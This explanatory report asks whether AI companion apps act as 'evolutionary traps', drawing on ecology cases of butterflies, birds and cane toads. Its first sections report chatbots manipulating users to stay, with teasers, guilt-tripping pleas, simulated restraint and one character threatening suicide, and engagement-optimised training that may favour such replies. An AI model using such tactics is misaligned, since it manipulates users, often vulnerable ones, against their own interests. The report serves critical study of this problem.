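De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie, said goodbye when told to, and received at random either one of the five tactics or a plain goodbye in reply. They could then stop or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people instead read a short exchange that ended in one of these six replies, with the plain goodbye made more neutral, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

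| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Intention to give up the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Teaser: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neediness: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

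Every tactic kept people in the chat longer than a plain goodbye did. The teaser kept them about 80 seconds longer, and the needy plea 26 seconds longer. The paper's headline figure, a 14-fold increase, is for the number of messages people sent after a teaser, compared with almost none after a plain goodbye.

Participants also reported how they felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity helped explain why the teaser worked. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five tactics, but not the extra time, perhaps because people wrote a quick complaint and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect. These findings rest on correlations between feelings and behaviour, so they can't firmly establish causes. A third experiment, with 1,160 people, gives better evidence on enjoyment because it compared randomly assigned groups. The teaser raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out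 of 100 but didn't change enjoyment. It worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to a tactic. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One participant reassured a pleading Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

Neediness and restraint made readers much more inclined to give up the app, while the teaser did not. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people aren't very good at noticing that a teaser is manipulative, though readers did rate all five tactics, including the teaser, as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. A summary of the research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people in the conversation when they perceive an intent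 to manipulate them. A company that tested its goodbyes for a day would find that all five tactics worked, but if it tracked users for months, it might drop the pleading and keep the teaser.

### Attraction and the cost of leaving

An octopus pot has an open mouth, and the octopus stays inside because it likes the shelter. A lobster pot attracts the lobster with bait and has a funnel that makes it hard to get out, so the time a lobster spends in the pot doesn't measure how much it likes being there.

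An app can likewise keep people by being appealing or by making it unpleasant to go. Let *a* be the appeal of continuing to talk to a companion, *b* the appeal of the best alternative, and *k* the cost of leaving, such as guilt or awkwardness. A person stays when

*a* + *k* > *b*,

but prefers the companion only when *a* > *b*. Suppose that *a* is 3 and *b* is 4. The person would rather see a friend, and leaves if going costs nothing. If a plea raises *k* to 2, they stay, although they like the companion no more than before.

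If a user stays longer after a companion app makes them feel guilty for leaving, that is therefore not evidence of the preference that Robertson and Hutto require for an evolutionary trap. They accept a bird's refusal to leave a site as a sign that it prefers the site, which is reasonable because the site doesn't pressure the bird to stay. Staying with a companion app counts as the same kind of evidence only if the app lets the user leave without pressure.

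The teaser works differently because it raises *a*. People stay because they are attracted by the prospect of a message worth reading, though apparently they don't enjoy the conversation more. But the attraction is only to the next message, and someone who stays another minute and a half to read it may still go out to meet friends. None of the experiments offered human company as the alternative.

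Making a conversation hard to leave can harm people, for example by keeping them up late, without meeting the definition of a trap. It could also help create a trap if the extra time made users more attached or let their friendships lapse. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign different goodbyes to regular users for several weeks, then record how often they came back and how much they saw other people. De Freitas and colleagues list long-term studies in natural settings among the work still to do.

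### Leaving for good

Giving up an app can be harder than ending a conversation. In November 2025, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues examined five of the most popular companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) for *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026). They followed a script for signing up, using the free features, subscribing and cancelling, and annotated recordings of what they saw. Of their 575 annotations, 276 marked dark patterns, which are designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, and 171 marked features that made the characters seem human.

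These totals depend on the annotators' judgement. Many of the dark patterns were ordinary sales tactics, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". Others use no emotional language but still make leaving harder. All five apps have their own currency, so users who quit may lose an unspent balance. Three have levels that measure the user's "relationship" with a character, and four give unclear information about how to unsubscribe.

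The researchers also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply began, "Wait, please don't go!" The characters on Linky and Replika asked why. HiWaifu's character walked away, and Paradot sent only a picture of its character with a blank expression. One message per app can't show how common such replies are.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but she said its farewell "made me second-guess everything". When she logged in again years later for the study, the chatbot wrote that it had missed her. When a man complained that he was tired of studying, his companion replied by wondering whether he would stop talking to it once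 his life improved, and he began to reassure it.

In the most extreme case, a possessive character on Character.AI threatened to kill itself when a woman tried to break up with it. She left anyway and is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Her reaction fits the experiment in which coercive replies made readers want to give up the app. Another participant had meant to leave an app but went back because its characters' moving faces seemed so lifelike. He seems to have returned out of attraction more than guilt.

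Chen and Hiniker recruited partly among people who had posted about their relationships online, so these accounts show what can happen but not how often. Apps could make leaving easier. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which is about teenagers, recommends that companions express no jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves. But *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of five Reddit communities, reports that no major platform has designed a way to end a relationship with a companion.

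### Seeking care and giving it

People may be polite to a pleading chatbot because they feel some responsibility for it. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) proposes that companions engage both the attachment system, which leads people to seek comfort from someone reliable when they are distressed, and the caregiving system, which leads them to comfort someone else who seems distressed. A companion that is always available and never judges may engage the attachment system unusually strongly, and one that expresses needs of its own engages the caregiving system. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who seems to need them.

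Some evidence suggests that users form strong attachments to AI companions. Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. But people who keep using Replika are presumably those who like it most. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that the studies do not show true attachment or a behavioural addiction.

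Karpas compares companions to an earlier machine that needed care, the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy that died if its owner neglected it. Some animals also exploit caregiving. In 1999 Rebecca Kilner, David Noble and Nicholas Davies showed that a lone cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest makes begging calls that sound like a whole brood, which leads the warblers to bring it enough food. The chick exploits care that the warblers were already prepared to give, and they never chose it over chicks of their own.

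De Freitas makes two predictions:

1. If researchers make people more attached to a companion, for example by personalizing it, its displays of distress should become better at keeping them in the conversation.
2. Feeling responsible for the AI, or guilty about leaving it, should help to explain any link between using a companion and seeing less of other people. This should hold even after researchers allow for the comfort that users get from it.

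Nobody appears to have tested either prediction directly, and the nearest results are inconclusive. Conversation length made no difference in De Freitas and colleagues' third experiment, but they tested only the teaser, which doesn't appeal to users' care. Neediness was the weakest of the five tactics, and guilt explained none of its effect. The theory would predict this for people who had known Jessie for 15 minutes, so the result doesn't count much against the theory.

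The second prediction matters more for whether companions are an evolutionary trap. If it is right, a companion could reduce people's contact with friends by receiving care that those friends would otherwise have received, even if people never came to prefer the companion. De Freitas suspects that adolescents, and older people who have lost family or pets, are especially vulnerable.

### Where the tactics come from

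De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulative goodbyes resulted from training, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. De Freitas thinks companies may not always realise their chatbots do this, according to *Manipulative tactics of AI chatbots*, a post by msg global, which employs one of the researchers.

Designers clearly built the currencies and relationship levels, but it is harder to tell who is responsible for the conversations. Some of the tactics probably come from characters that users wrote. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the audit sampled popular characters rather than a single companion made by the company. Linky has a category for "yandere" characters, whose love is obsessive and sometimes violent. The character that threatened suicide was a user's version of a mentally ill man from a book. Possessive replies suit such characters, and some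 people may choose them for that reason.

Selection for engagement could produce the same replies without anyone writing them. Chai's early reward model counted a reply as successful if the user sent at least two more messages. People sent an average of 3.6 messages after a teaser and 0.2 after a plain goodbye, so a model trained this way should learn to favour teasers. Yet of the five apps that used manipulative replies, Chai used them least often. Evidently, training for long conversations doesn't have to make these replies common. However, the researchers reached Chai's chatbots through an automated interface, which may not have selected replies the way the app does.

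Flourish's clean record shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay. De Freitas and colleagues take this as evidence that a company's aims shape how its app behaves. They may be right, but Flourish also differed from the other apps in having a single wellness-focused character and no premium features to sell, and we can't tell from one app which difference mattered.

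A company could find out where these tactics come from by sending the same goodbyes to its model before and after each stage of training, with and without a character description. If "You're leaving already?" appeared from the start, the model probably learned it from human writing. If it became common only after training on engagement, selection for engagement would be the more likely cause. Outside researchers could run the same test on open models, but for most commercial companions they can only test the finished app.

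## A butterfly's local extinction and whether human populations could decline the same way

An evolutionary trap harms the animals that choose badly, but ecologists worry about traps mainly because the losses can add up until a whole population dies out. Few studies have documented this. Singer and Parmesan (2018) describe one case in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource*. A Nevada population of Edith's checkerspot, a butterfly of western North America, adopted a new food plant, abandoned its old one, and died out when the new plant became unsuitable. The case is unusual because the new plant was better for the butterflies at first.

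### A better plant

The butterflies lived around the edge of Schneider's Meadow, a spring-fed cattle pasture in Carson City, and had one generation a year. Their traditional food plant was blue-eyed Mary, a small annual that dries up early in the season. Caterpillars that feed longer in spring become females that lay more eggs, but they lay them later, so many of their offspring starve when the plant dies.

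Ranchers had brought a European weed, narrow-leaved plantain, to the United States in hay, and it probably reached Nevada more than 100 years ago, according to the University of Plymouth. Plantain stays green until the caterpillars have finished feeding. Caterpillars grew about 18% more slowly on it, but in a 1982 field experiment, 24% of those on plantain survived to the second caterpillar stage, compared with 4% of those on blue-eyed Mary. Three other experiments in the 1980s also favoured plantain. Caterpillars from a population that had never encountered plantain survived on it just as well as local ones, so the butterflies didn't need to adapt to benefit from it.

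Introduced plants that trap butterflies usually do harm from the start. For example, *The Invasive Plant, Alliaria petiolata, Is an Ecological Trap* describes a native butterfly that sometimes prefers to lay its eggs on garlic mustard, where its caterpillars can't survive.

To measure preference, Singer placed each female on the two plants in turn. He counted a plant as accepted if she curled her abdomen and extended her egg-laying organ for three seconds, and he moved her before she could lay. If she accepted one plant and then refused the other, she preferred the first.

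| Year | Females that preferred plantain |
|---|---|
| 1982 | about 7% |
| 1990 | about 50% |
| 2005 | 100% |
| 2007 | 100% |

The butterflies' growing preference for plantain evolved rather than being learned. The team caught butterflies in 1983 and 1990 and raised their offspring in the laboratory on blue-eyed Mary. The 1990 offspring preferred plantain more than the 1983 offspring did.

### After the cattle left

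In 1993 Singer, Parmesan and their colleague Chris Thomas warned that the butterflies were coming to depend on a way of managing land that people could change faster than butterflies could evolve. In late 2005, after the death of the rancher Harry Schneider, the meadow changed owners and grazing stopped. The share of plantains surrounded by taller vegetation rose from under 10% before grazing stopped to 96% by March 2007. Blue-eyed Mary grew mostly on drier ground, where the grass hardly spread, and only about 10% of those plants were surrounded.

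Edith's checkerspot needs warmth. When the researchers later measured temperatures where the butterflies lay their eggs, plantains in the open were 13.4°C warmer than the air above, but plantains among tall plants were only 6.0°C warmer. In 2007, all 38 groups of eggs or caterpillars that the researchers found were on plantain. By 2008 the grass had thinned and most plantains stood in the open again, but the butterflies had gone, and the researchers found no eggs or caterpillars on any plant that year or in 2009, 2010 or 2012.

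In 2014 Singer and Parmesan went back to confirm the extinction and found nine webs of caterpillars, all on blue-eyed Mary. The nearest known population was 37.7 km away, a long way for such a sedentary butterfly. That population had boomed after a fire in 2012 made the butterfly's food plants there larger and longer-lived, so the newcomers plausibly came from it. Singer writes in *A poison'd chalice tale* that he and Parmesan were horrified at first because the discovery seemed to spoil their story.

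The cause of the extinction is a good inference, but nobody compared survival on the two plants in 2007. Singer and Parmesan base it on the timing, the temperatures and the history of other warmth-loving butterflies, such as the large blue, which disappeared from Britain after rabbits stopped keeping the grass short. They argue that the population would probably have survived if some females had still used blue-eyed Mary. But plantain may also have saved the butterflies earlier, because after a record frost in January 1988 the survivors were confined to a small, sheltered area where no blue-eyed Mary grew.

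Singer and Parmesan say that no published definition of a trap fits the butterfly's case, and they call it an "eco-evolutionary trap". Robertson and Hutto's criteria nearly fit if one applies them year by year. In the 1980s plantain was the better choice, so there was no trap. By 2007 every female tested preferred plantain, though it was very probably worse than blue-eyed Mary, which would make it a severe trap.

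In California, the same species recovered from a similar change because some butterflies had kept to the old plant. *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host* (Singer and Parmesan, 2019) describes a group of connected populations in a forest where logging began around 1967. Logging killed the traditional food plant in the clearings, and fires made another plant there live longer. Butterflies colonised the new plant and flourished on it for about 20 years, then vanished from the clearings. The group survived because others still used the old plant in the unlogged forest.

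Companions could create a similar risk for people, although this is only an analogy. Someone might benefit from a companion for years and let their friendships lapse before its maker changes or withdraws it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A study that measured benefit before the change would find no trap. The person's neglected friends may have moved on by then, whereas the butterflies had blue-eyed Mary growing nearby.

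### How a small population gets stuck in bad habitat

A trap can also wipe out a population that starts with many animals in good habitat. In *Ecological traps in changing environments*, Kokko and Sutherland (2001) used a mathematical model to show that this can happen through an Allee effect, in which a population's growth rate per individual falls when the population becomes small.

In the model, birds choose between habitats A and B. Each contains territories that range from good to useless, and each bird takes what looks like the best one still free. The probability that a brood survives to leave the nest in the *n*th-best territory of habitat A is

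*f*(*n*) = 0.75 × [1 − (0.00167*n*)¹·⁸],

where 1.8 is a power. The best territory therefore succeeds about 75% of the time, and the 599th almost never. Habitat B is 15% worse throughout, so its best territory succeeds about 64% of the time. Then something reduces the success of every territory in A by the same percentage without changing how it looks. A new predator might do this.

One of the two kinds of bird in the model lays four eggs a year. Half of the adults survive each year, so an adult breeds twice on average, and a quarter of the fledged young survive their first winter. If the average success is *f*, an adult produces

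4 × 0.25 × *f* / (1 − 0.5) = 2*f*

surviving young over its life. The population therefore holds steady when *f* is 0.5, grows when it is higher and shrinks when it is lower. The other kind of bird lives longer and has smaller broods, but breaks even at the same point.

Suppose that A loses 35% of its quality. Its best territory now succeeds only 49% of the time, slightly less than a bird needs to replace itself. Birds that don't notice the change will still fill about 209 territories in A before any of them tries B. The formula gives these results for populations of different sizes:

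| Number of birds | In A | In B | Average success with old preferences | Average success if birds know about the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 255 | 145 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 600 | 333 | 267 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The birds prefer A, although it is the worse territory. With 400 birds, crowding pushes enough of them into B for the population to grow. With 200, they all fit into A, and the population shrinks although B could easily support it. Less competition normally helps a small population recover, but here it lets every bird settle in A.

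A run of bad luck can push a population below the size at which crowding protects it. Kokko and Sutherland simulated 200 breeding seasons, 100 times for each set of conditions, with a 3% chance each year of a catastrophe that halved survival. When birds kept their old preferences, a 35% loss of quality in A gave an extinction risk of more than 50%, and only 10% of populations still had more than 100 birds at the end. With a 40% loss, the risk reached 90%. No population died out if its birds knew about the change, and these populations typically ended with 400 to 600 birds. Populations could also survive if natural selection or learning changed their preferences quickly enough.

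These results concern hypothetical birds, and the butterfly evidence doesn't confirm them. By 2007 no female at Schneider's Meadow preferred the old plant, so a larger population might have fared no better. Good evidence shows that crowding affects where animals live, but it doesn't always push them into better habitat. Boström-Einarsson, Bonin and colleagues (2025), in *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss*, studied damselfish on reefs in Papua New Guinea. The fish prefer live coral, which is also better for them, and adults moved onto dead coral only where the remaining live coral was extremely crowded. Young fish were then more likely to settle on dead coral if an adult was already there.

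### What happens when the bad option never fills up

Applying the model to people requires two changes, both inferences rather than findings. Population size in the model means the number of birds, and the nearest human equivalent is the number of people looking for company, which could fall a long way even if the total number of people did not.

In the model, habitat A gets worse as it fills, which sends birds to B. An AI companion has no capacity limit, so crowding would never send its users back to human company. A large population would therefore lose the protection it has in the model. But this alone would not create an Allee effect, because the companion would be equally harmful, or harmless, however many people used it.

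Human company also differs from a territory because it requires other people. A bird does better when its competitors leave, whereas someone looking for a friend does worse if potential friends stay at home with their chatbots. This could create an Allee effect. Let *s* be the share of people who still look for human company, and suppose that an evening spent looking for it succeeds with probability *s* and is otherwise wasted. If good human company has a benefit of 1 and a companion 0.2 (both invented numbers), looking for people is the better choice when

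*s* × 1 > 0.2.

If 60% of people are still looking for human company, it is on average three times as good as the AI companion. If only 10% are, the companion is twice as good as human company. Anyone who chose the companion then would be choosing the better option, so they would not be in a trap. But everyone could be five times better off if they all went back to seeking each other's company. A study that compared options one person at a time would not detect this loss.

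Friendship is less fragile than this calculation suggests. People don't look for friends at random each evening, and most need only a few. Someone may also use an AI companion at two in the morning, when no friend would be awake, and still turn up for dinner the next day. But a person whose two closest friends withdraw loses a great deal, even if the rest of the town is still sociable. People also copy each other, as the young damselfish seem to, so a group of friends might take up AI companions together.

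The limited evidence suggests that human company is still easy enough to find. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who gave up AI for two weeks saw others in person more often, although most of their friends presumably kept using it. But the experiment assigned individuals rather than groups, so it could not show how one person's AI use affects others. To test this, researchers could offer AI companions to some whole school classes or student residences and not to others, then measure loneliness among the students who chose not to use them.

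### How many people use companions

Estimates of how many people turn to AI for companionship or emotional support vary widely because surveys measure different things. In February 2026, 4% of American adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Younger people do so more often, as Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports. Using a looser category, Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social dealings with AI.

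The figures for teenagers differ even more. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), based on a survey from autumn 2025, found that 16% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% did so a few times a month or more. Its broad definition, which included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions, may explain part of the gap.

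Children younger than 13 use chatbots too, although the most popular ones officially exclude them. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), more than a third of American 9-year-olds have used one.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, gives a better idea of what they use AI for. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or about a third of all the children surveyed. A quarter of the children who had these discussions, or about 8% of all those surveyed, sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people did. Among AI users, 40% had practised conversations or social skills with it, which could lead them towards other people.

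In the same survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. This is weak evidence about companions, because "AI" included homework tools and the summaries in search results. Common Sense Media also leaves open whether AI use makes children lonely or lonely children use more AI.

Most young people with a companion have friends as well. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world, 33% said they had an AI companion and 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Even if everyone without such a friendship had a companion, the overlap would be at least

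93% + 33% − 100% = 26% of young people,

or nearly four in five of those with a companion. A companion doesn't usually replace every friend, then, though the survey can't show whether people see their friends less often than they otherwise would.

### Friendship, dating and births

People's social lives were shrinking before AI companions became common. Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection* reports that the share of American adults with no close friends rose from 3% in 1990 to 12% in 2021, while the share with ten or more fell from 33% to 13%. The 2021 figures may exaggerate the change because they were collected during the pandemic, but they predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

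Dating and births had also been falling for years. The psychologist Jean Twenge reported that about 85% of American high-school seniors in earlier generations went on dates, but only 56% did in 2015. The American fertility rate fell from about 2.1 children per woman in 2007 to about 1.6 in 2023. Companions can't have caused declines that happened before people used them, but they could make dating and births fall faster. People with fewer friends may also be more likely to want a companion, so friendlessness and companion use could rise together even if companions did no harm.

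The evidence on whether companions affect these trends is much better for friendship than for births. Experiments lasting a few weeks have found small and mixed effects on people's social lives, but they are far too short to detect an effect on how many children people have.

A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much companions could currently reduce births. If the 4% of American adults who use chatbots for companionship would otherwise have had an average number of children, and companions stopped all of them from having any, births would fall by 4%. The fertility rate has fallen by about 24% since 2007. The real effect of companions must be far smaller than 4%, since some users are past childbearing age, already have children or will have them anyway. The limit could be higher among young adults, who use chatbots more for emotional support, and it will rise if more people use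 companions.

Romantic AI companions seem more likely than friendly ones to affect births. PsyPost's *Study explores how virtual girlfriend experiences tap evolved relationship motivations* describes an argument that they change how people find partners. In an ordinary relationship both people have to choose each other, so looking for one risks rejection, but an AI partner accepts everyone. This might give some people less reason to look for a human partner. It might equally comfort people who would have stayed single anyway, and we can't tell from the argument alone which is more common.

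### Could companions change human evolution?

Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, has written a paper on what AI might do over many generations, summarised in Neuroscience News' *How AI Could Shape Human Evolution in Subtle Yet Profound Ways*. He treats people's dealings with AI like those between species, such as hosts and parasites. He predicts selection on attention spans, personality types and susceptibility to mood disorders, and says AI friends and lovers are "likely already affecting mating success".

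Brooks explains the reasoning for general readers in *Smaller brains?* (Daily Maverick, 2025). AI and people may begin as mutualists, species that each provide something the other needs, but mutualists can evolve into parasites. Brooks argues that social media has already made this change, since it began by keeping people in touch and now takes time that many of them need for sleep and each other. If AI captures attention so well that it affects who has children, people who can resist it might become more common. Alternatively, our descendants might feel less lonely without human company and become more solitary.

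In a *Los Angeles Times* article, Brooks (2021) sided "with the machines and against the puritans" and suggested that artificial intimacy could make sexuality more relaxed and humane if societies were mature enough to give it a chance.

The evolutionary argument, like many accounts of mismatch, is hard to test because it allows for opposite outcomes. People might evolve to resist AI or to need each other less, and Brooks also suggests that they might become warier of anyone they meet through a screen. The comparison with parasites has a similar weakness, because a parasite harms its host by definition, and whether companions do harm is disputed. Another of Brooks's predictions is that AI will speed up a recent trend towards smaller brains, but the anthropologists Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski disputed the evidence for that trend in 2022.

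The speed of evolution is a more serious problem. Breeders estimate how much a trait will change in one generation with the equation

response = heritability × selection differential,

where the selection differential is the difference between the average parent and the average member of the population. Suppose that the 4% of people most drawn to companions have no children at all. If attraction to companions follows a normal distribution, the average parent will be 0.09 standard deviations less drawn to them than the average person. With an invented heritability of 0.3, the next generation will be about 0.03 standard deviations less drawn to companions. A change of one full standard deviation would take about 37 generations, or roughly 1,000 years, and companions would have to keep the same effect on births throughout.

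The butterflies changed much faster because they bred every year, the heritability of their preference was about 0.9, and caterpillars were several times more likely to survive on the new plant. The share of females that preferred plantain still took eight generations to rise from 7% to 50%. Eight human generations is more than 200 years, while companions built on modern language models have changed greatly in less than five years. Brooks accepts that any genetic effects will probably be small compared with the immediate effects on people's lives and on culture.

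## Quolls and cane toads: learning to avoid a trap

The butterflies' preference for plantain took years to spread, because it evolved through some females leaving more offspring than others. An animal that can learn may escape a trap within its own lifetime, if its first mistake doesn't kill it. Biologists in Australia have tried to help predators learn to avoid cane toads in this way.

### Why predators eat toads and die

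Cane toads were introduced to Australia in 1935 to control beetles in sugar cane. They failed, and spread across the tropical north. A threatened toad secretes heart poisons from glands behind its head. Most Australian predators have no evolutionary history with toads, and Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) write in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* that these predators die within minutes of trying to eat one. In Kakadu National Park, populations of the northern quoll, a cat-sized marsupial carnivore, crashed shortly after toads arrived, and several died out. Freshwater crocodiles and goannas (large monitor lizards) have also suffered heavy losses.

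Toads presumably look like large frogs to these predators, and frogs used to be safe to eat. But toads don't fully fit the strict definition of a trap. In *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist*, Pettit, Ward-Fear and Shine (2020) offered toad legs and harmless food to two species of goanna at 41 sites. Where toads had not yet arrived, 60% of the lizards ate the toad leg, but they ate the chicken, eggs and sardines more often. They accepted toads without preferring them to other food, which falls short of Robertson and Hutto's first criterion. Even so, toads are so deadly that acceptance alone is enough to destroy a population.

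### Training quolls with a meal that makes them sick

Many animals learn to avoid a food that has made them ill, sometimes after a single meal. Psychologists call this conditioned taste aversion. Conservationists can use it to teach a predator to avoid toads, by feeding the predator a toad too small to kill it, with a chemical added to cause nausea.

*Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator* (O'Donnell, Webb and Shine, 2010) reports the first field trial with quolls. The researchers gave each of 31 captive-bred juveniles a dead toad weighing less than 2 grams, dosed with the drug thiabendazole, and left another 31 untrained. A day or two later, they filmed 19 of the trained quolls with a small live toad. One male bit it and let go, and the others rejected or ignored it. They then fitted all 62 quolls with radio collars and released them where toads lived.

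| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Daily survival, males | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Daily survival, females | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Males known to have died from toads | 2 of 14 | 5 of 17 |
| Females known to have died from toads | 0 of 16 | 0 of 15 |

The daily survival rates make survival look worse than it was, because they count quolls that left the study area as lost. At a rate of 0.58 a day, fewer than 1 in 200 untrained males would remain after ten days. But the comparison between groups is encouraging, and the researchers watched untrained quolls attack large toads, convulse and die within hours of release. Males did worse than females, probably because they are bolder and don't sniff a strange animal before biting it.

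Training failed for two males, which attacked large toads. They may not have felt sick enough, or a big, moving toad may have seemed too different from the tiny dead one.

Later releases in Kakadu tested whether trained quolls could breed among toads. Cremona, Spencer and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding the last supper*, used genetic tests to identify the mothers of 12 wild-born quolls, and found that trained females had surviving children and grandchildren. The tests don't show how the young avoided poisoning. They may have learned from their mothers, or from getting sick after eating a small toad. Some of the avoidance may also be inherited. In breeding experiments cited by Pettit and colleagues, the offspring of quolls from toad-infested areas were less willing to eat toad than those of quolls from toad-free areas.

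### Trials on whole populations

The next step was to train wild quolls by leaving baits for them. Indigo (2023), in *Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level*, baited three populations in the Kimberley region of Western Australia before toads arrived and left four unbaited. The baited populations fell by 94%, compared with 65% for the unbaited ones.

Training probably did not make quolls keener on toads. Indigo did not assign the sites at random, so the baited populations may already have been in more danger. The dose may also have been too low. Most animals lost their aversion within 120 days, and earlier studies that reported longer-lasting aversion may have included quolls born wary of toads.

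In trials, researchers tried to teach wild goannas to avoid cane toads by dangling small live ones in front of them on a fishing pole. Australian Geographic's *Baby cane toads to teach goannas important lesson* reports that trained lizards lived for up to 500 days, while no untrained lizard lived longer than 183 days. These are maximums, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical lizard survived.

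The first toads to reach a new area are usually adults, so the first toad a goanna eats is likely to kill it. In a larger trial, researchers therefore released about 200,000 eggs, tadpoles and young toads at three of seven sites just before the adults arrived, according to Scientific American's *Releasing Baby Cane Toads Teaches Predators to Avoid Toxic Adults*. Goanna numbers fell by up to 94% at the untreated sites. Molloy (2024), in *Young 'teachers' help native wildlife avoid deadly cane toads*, reports that numbers at the treated sites ended at between 35% and 140% of their earlier level, so at least one treated site still lost about two-thirds of its goannas.

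These "teacher toads" may avoid the problem of fading aversion. Quolls trained with a single bait had to remember that one experience, but once toads breed in an area, small ones are always present, so each new goanna can learn from one and survive.

Ward-Fear and colleagues offered crocodiles baits made from toad carcasses with the poisonous parts removed. Crocodiles took 92% of the toad baits on the first day and 51% on the fifth. At the site with the clearest result, they ate 76% of the chicken offered alongside on the fifth day but only 26% of the toad, so fullness alone does not explain the drop. A year later, crocodiles in one gorge took the baits readily at first and then stopped sooner than before, which suggests they had partly forgotten the lesson but relearned it quickly.

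The team reports that crocodile deaths at another gorge fell by 95% after baiting. Rangers found 63 dead crocodiles there in 2020 and 12 in 2021, the year of the baiting. But the 95% figure compares the whole 2020 season with only the 3 deaths after baiting ended in 2021, and the 9 deaths before then were already far fewer than 63. Deaths did not fall at the one unbaited site nearby, which supports the case for baiting, though one small site is a weak comparison.

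### What an animal needs in order to learn

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* divides learning into four stages. An animal has to notice a cue, respond to it, experience the result and change its behaviour. Training with small toads changes the third stage by making the result survivable. An animal that survives may still learn nothing if the result comes too late. For example, a frog that lays its eggs in a pond and leaves will never find out that the pond dried up. The animal also has to connect the result with its cause, which is hard if, for example, it catches a disease from one of many companions.

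Nausea after eating a toad meets all of these conditions, and animals are predisposed to link sickness with food. How fast they learn this link matters too. In earlier experiments that Pettit and colleagues describe, yellow-spotted monitors that had never encountered toads before all ate a second one when offered it, but no lace monitor did. Lace monitors have coped much better with the toads' arrival.

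Learning can also lead an animal into a trap. Gannets learned to follow fishing boats for discarded fish, which are easy to catch but poor food for their chicks. The adult gets its reward immediately, but the harm to its chick comes later, so more experience with boats only strengthens the habit.

Animals are also slow to give up an option that has always been unreliable from day to day but good on average, because a run of bad results looks like ordinary bad luck. Psychologists call this persistence the partial reinforcement effect.

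### Selection, learning and the habitat of one's birth

Kokko and Sutherland compared three ways the birds in their model might escape from a habitat that had got worse without their noticing. In one version, birds inherited their habitat preference from a parent, so natural selection could change it. In another, birds preferred the same habitat again after breeding successfully and the other one after failing. In the third, each bird preferred the kind of habitat where it was born.

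Selection worked about as well as perfect knowledge when birds' inherited preferences varied widely. With half as much variation, it was often too slow, and in one set of simulations only about 10% of populations recovered to a fairly large size. Selection worked better in short-lived birds because their generations are shorter.

Learning worked better in long-lived birds because fewer of their breeders are beginners who have had no chance to learn. If half the adults die each year, half of the breeders are always beginners, compared with a fifth if only a fifth die.

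Preferring one's birthplace was the most reliable rule. It prevented every extinction and kept populations within 100 birds of the size they would have reached with perfect knowledge. The rule works because good habitats produce more young, so a bird that has hatched and survived probably came from a good place, even if neither it nor its parents could tell.

Natural selection can't adapt people to AI companions on any useful timescale. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, review research on evolutionary rescue, in which a population avoids extinction by adapting. Rescue depends on how much relevant genetic variation the population has and on whether it adapts as fast as its environment changes. Human generations are far too long for people to keep up with changes in AI companions. Selection would also work only through some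 people having fewer children, which is part of the harm a remedy is supposed to prevent.

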